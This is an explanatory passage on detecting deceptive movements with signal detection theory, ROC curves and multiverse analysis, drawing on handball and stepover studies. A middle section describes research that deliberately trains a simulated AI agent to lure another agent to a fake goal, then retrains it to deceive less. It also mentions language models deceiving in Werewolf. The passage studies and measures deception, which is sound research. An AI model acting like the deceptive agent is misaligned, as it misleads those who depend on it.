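People who judge movements also have cut-offs. The measures of sensitivity (d′) and bias (c) in the rugby studies come from *signal detection theory*, which models an observer as saying "fake" when the evidence for it is strong enough. Bias reflects the observer's *criterion*, which is how much evidence they require.

Cañal-Bruland and Schmidt (2009), in *Response bias in judging deceptive movements*, used the theory to study handball penalties. Observers watched videos and judged whether the penalty taker threw the ball at the goal or only pretended to. According to Güldenpenning and colleagues, the observers were 25 skilled goalkeepers, 50 skilled field players and 50 novices. The researchers wanted to know whether having made such throws helps people judge them. Field players have watched and made many, whereas goalkeepers have mostly watched.

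Both groups of skilled players told fakes from throws better than the novices did, and goalkeepers were as sensitive as field players. That suggests experience of watching throws is enough to develop this sensitivity, although, as Raffan and colleagues point out, the goalkeepers may have had some practice at throwing. Only the goalkeepers' criterion was biased towards saying "fake".

An invented example shows how this affects a count. Suppose 100 throws are genuine and 100 are fakes, and that field players and goalkeepers both have a d′ of 1.5. A field player with no bias labels 77 of the fakes and 23 of the genuine throws as fake. A goalkeeper whose criterion is half a standard deviation lower labels 89 of the fakes and 40 of the genuine throws as fake. The field player therefore counts 100 fakes and the goalkeeper counts 129, although they can tell fakes from genuine throws equally well.

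Cañal-Bruland and Schmidt suggested that goalkeepers are biased towards seeing fakes because they have learned how common fakes are in penalties, or because missing a fake is worse for them than wrongly suspecting one. Either would be a good reason to demand less evidence before calling a throw a fake. But researchers who use experts to label movements may import habits the experts formed in matches, where the mix of fakes and genuine throws could be quite different from the mix in the recordings.

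Bias can also come from the movement itself. Jackson, Barton and colleagues (2018), in *Stepovers and Signal Detection*, tested 48 female footballers on the stepover, in which a player moves a foot across the ball as if to take it one way and then takes it the other. They told the participants that half of the actions would be deceptive. Both skilled and less skilled players were still biased towards judging actions genuine, the less skilled more strongly. Since everyone knew the odds, the bias probably arose because the stepovers were convincing.

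In *Knowledge is Power?*, players got worse at detecting deceptive intent when they were told how likely each outcome was. This information biased their answers more on deceptive actions than on genuine ones, and affected low-skilled players more than high-skilled ones.

### The ROC curve

If an observer's cut-off can move, a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates shows only one of the results the observer could have produced. A *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve shows all of them by plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the cut-off changes.

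The robot arm's sweep contains four points on such a curve. A 10 cm cut-off gives 31% hits and almost no false alarms, 5 cm gives 77.5% and 4.8%, and 3 cm gives 89.5% and 15.9%. A cut-off low enough to label every reach would give 100% for both. An uninformative score would produce a straight diagonal line, because the two rates would always be equal.

In the invented handball example, the field player and the goalkeeper are at different points on the same curve. A novice is on a lower curve, closer to the diagonal, and cannot move to the higher curve by becoming more suspicious.

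The area under the curve summarises the whole sweep in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive movement scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. For the arm, the deceptive reach's score minus the honest reach's score has a mean of 8 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm (the square root of 3² + 4²), so the deceptive reach scores higher about 94.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a useless score.

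This area does not depend on any one cut-off, but d′ can. For the arm, d′ rises from about 2.25 at 3 cm to 2.83 at 10 cm, even though the score and the reaches are the same. The formula for d′ assumes that honest and deceptive scores vary equally, but here the deceptive ones vary more. The same problem could affect the handball comparison. Goalkeepers and field players used different criteria, so if fakes vary more than genuine throws, equal values of d′ would not guarantee that both groups were on the same curve.

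An ROC curve can also fall below the diagonal. At the two earliest stopping points in the stepover study, less skilled players had negative values of d′, meaning they accepted fakes as genuine more often than they accepted genuine actions. Jackson and colleagues attribute this to exaggeration, which can make a fake look more genuine than a genuine action. The players' answers still carried information, because reversing them would have beaten guessing. For the same reason, the Rogan-Gladen correction works for a test that performs worse than chance, and fails only when the hit and false-alarm rates are equal.

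Jackson and colleagues also drew ROC curves, but theirs show how well a player's accuracy identifies her as high-skilled or low-skilled. The largest area under a curve, 0.94, came from deceptive trials that showed only the lower body and stopped just before the foot passed in front of the ball. This is a good result for a test of expertise, but it doesn't measure how well stepovers can be told apart from genuine moves.

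Most labels can be wrong even when the area under the curve is high. In the arm's original data, 155 of the 203 reaches labelled at 5 cm were deceptive, or 76%. If the data had only 20 deceptive reaches, that share would fall to about 24%, but the ROC curve would be the same because neither of its two rates depends on how common deception is. *WOLF* (2025), which studies language models playing the deception game Werewolf, also plots precision (the share of labelled cases that are really deceptive) against the hit rate, because deception is relatively rare compared with truth. Deception is probably relatively rare in many movement settings too, so a sweep should report precision wherever the true labels are known.

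### A sweep over a trained agent's movements

Published threshold sweeps of deceptive movement seem to be rare. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) ran one on simulated agents in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*. They aimed to make AI systems less deceptive by training them to represent themselves and others in similar ways.

In their simulation, a blue agent can tell which of two landmarks is the goal and which is a fake. A red agent cannot, so it tends to follow the blue one, and it gets trapped if it reaches the fake. The researchers trained one blue agent with a reward for having the red agent near the fake. They trained another, the honest baseline, with a reward only for approaching the goal. They then trained the deceptive agent further, still with its deceptive reward, to make its internal activity more similar when the red agent was nearby and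 when it was not.

Comparing the three agents required deciding which individual actions were deceptive. Moving towards the fake while the red agent is close might be deceptive, but the goal could lie in nearly the same direction. The rule therefore has two cut-offs. An action counts as deceptive if the agent's speed towards the fake is above one cut-off and the cosine of the angle between the directions to the fake and the goal is below the other. The cosine is 1 when both landmarks are in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so a low value means that they are well separated.

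Carauleanu and colleagues counted deceptive actions over a grid of values for both cut-offs, using eight random seeds. The retrained agent took fewer deceptive actions than the deceptive baseline for most values and behaved more like the honest one. This is much better evidence than a count at one pair of cut-offs. The honest baseline also shows how many actions the rule labels as deceptive when there is no reward for deceiving.

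Results from some parts of the grid are more trustworthy than others. Suppose an agent moves straight to the goal at a speed of 1, with the fake 60 degrees to one side. Its speed in the direction of the fake and the cosine of the angle are both 0.5. With cut-offs of 0.4 for speed and 0.6 for the cosine, this direct movement counts as deceptive. If we swap the two cut-offs, it doesn't. In general, at a speed of 1, the rule can label a direct movement to the goal as deceptive only when the cosine cut-off is higher than the speed cut-off, so we would want the result to hold where the cosine cut-off is no higher than the speed cut-off.

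The researchers also averaged the difference between agents over the whole grid, but that average depends on where the grid stops. Adding a hundred very strict combinations at which no agent's actions qualify would bring every average difference closer to zero without changing how any agent moved.

The rule counts each action separately, so one long approach to the fake counts many times. An agent that made one slow feint could score higher than an agent that made three quick ones. The rule also doesn't take into account whether the red agent went near the fake as a result. The sweep supports the claim that retraining reduced movement towards the fake, but it is weaker evidence about how many times the agent deceived.

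### Sweeping the other choices

The cut-off is only one of the choices that affect a count. A *multiverse analysis*, which Sara Steegen and three colleagues proposed in 2016, repeats an analysis for every reasonable combination of choices. *Specification-curve analysis*, which Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson developed, plots the results from smallest to largest and shows the choices that produced each result beneath it. Readers can then see whether a particular choice produces the high or low results.

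Suppose actor A made 1,000 reaches in all and actor B made 200, and that A's honest reaches always bend 2.5 cm towards the decoy while B's are straight. To decide who deceives more, we must choose a cut-off (3 or 8 cm), a baseline (a straight line or the actor's own honest path) and a measure (the number of feints or their share of all reaches). That gives eight analyses. The table shows A's result divided by B's, so a value above 1 means A deceives more.

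| Baseline | Cut-off | Number of feints | Share of reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3 cm | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Straight line | 8 cm | 0 | 0 |
| Own honest path | 3 cm | 0 | 0 |
| Own honest path | 8 cm | 0 | 0 |

A leads in only one of the eight analyses. The specification curve would be flat at zero for six analyses and then rise to 0.5 and 2.5. Counting feints from a straight line at a range of thresholds would have shown that the ranking reverses between 3 and 8 cm, but not that it also reverses when we use A's own baseline or divide by the number of reaches.

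The proportion of analyses in which A leads, one in eight, depends on which options we included, so it isn't a 12.5% chance that A deceives more. If we had used 3 and 3.5 cm as the cut-offs, A would have led in two analyses out of eight. The analyses also answer different questions. Someone predicting which actor will produce more feints in a day needs the number, while someone deciding whether to trust the next reach needs the share. We can miss such differences in a large multiverse if we treat every combination as an attempt to answer the same question.

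The multiverse should also include the rules for sorting deceptions into types. *AgentDecept* gives each deceptive record one main type, checking first for falsification, then for equivocation and finally for concealment. The scheme it adapted allows several types at once. A record with both a false statement and a concealed fact therefore counts only as falsification under the first rule, but as both falsification and concealment under the second. Similarly, a reach that stays ambiguous for half its length and then swings towards the decoy could count as disguise, deceit or both.

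### A jar between the bottles

Suppose we learn that in the 200 reaches with the larger deviations, the arm was going around a jar, not feinting. Every number in the first sweep would stay the same, but the ROC curve would show how well sideways deviation detects reaches around a jar.

A sweep can show whether a result depends on the cut-off, but not whether the score measures deception, which depends on where the true labels came from and what they mean. Similarly, under the rules in *AgentDecept*, a departure from a clean reference run is not enough to make a software agent's record deceptive. To test whether the arm's deviation was deceptive, we would have to take the jar away or blindfold the observer and see whether the deviation remained.

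The score can also miss deceptions. Suppose that in 100 of the 1,000 reaches recorded as honest, the arm misled people through the angle of its elbow while its hand moved as usual. There would then be 300 deceptive reaches, but the corrected total would still be 200 at every cut-off. Getting the same total each time would make the wrong number look trustworthy.
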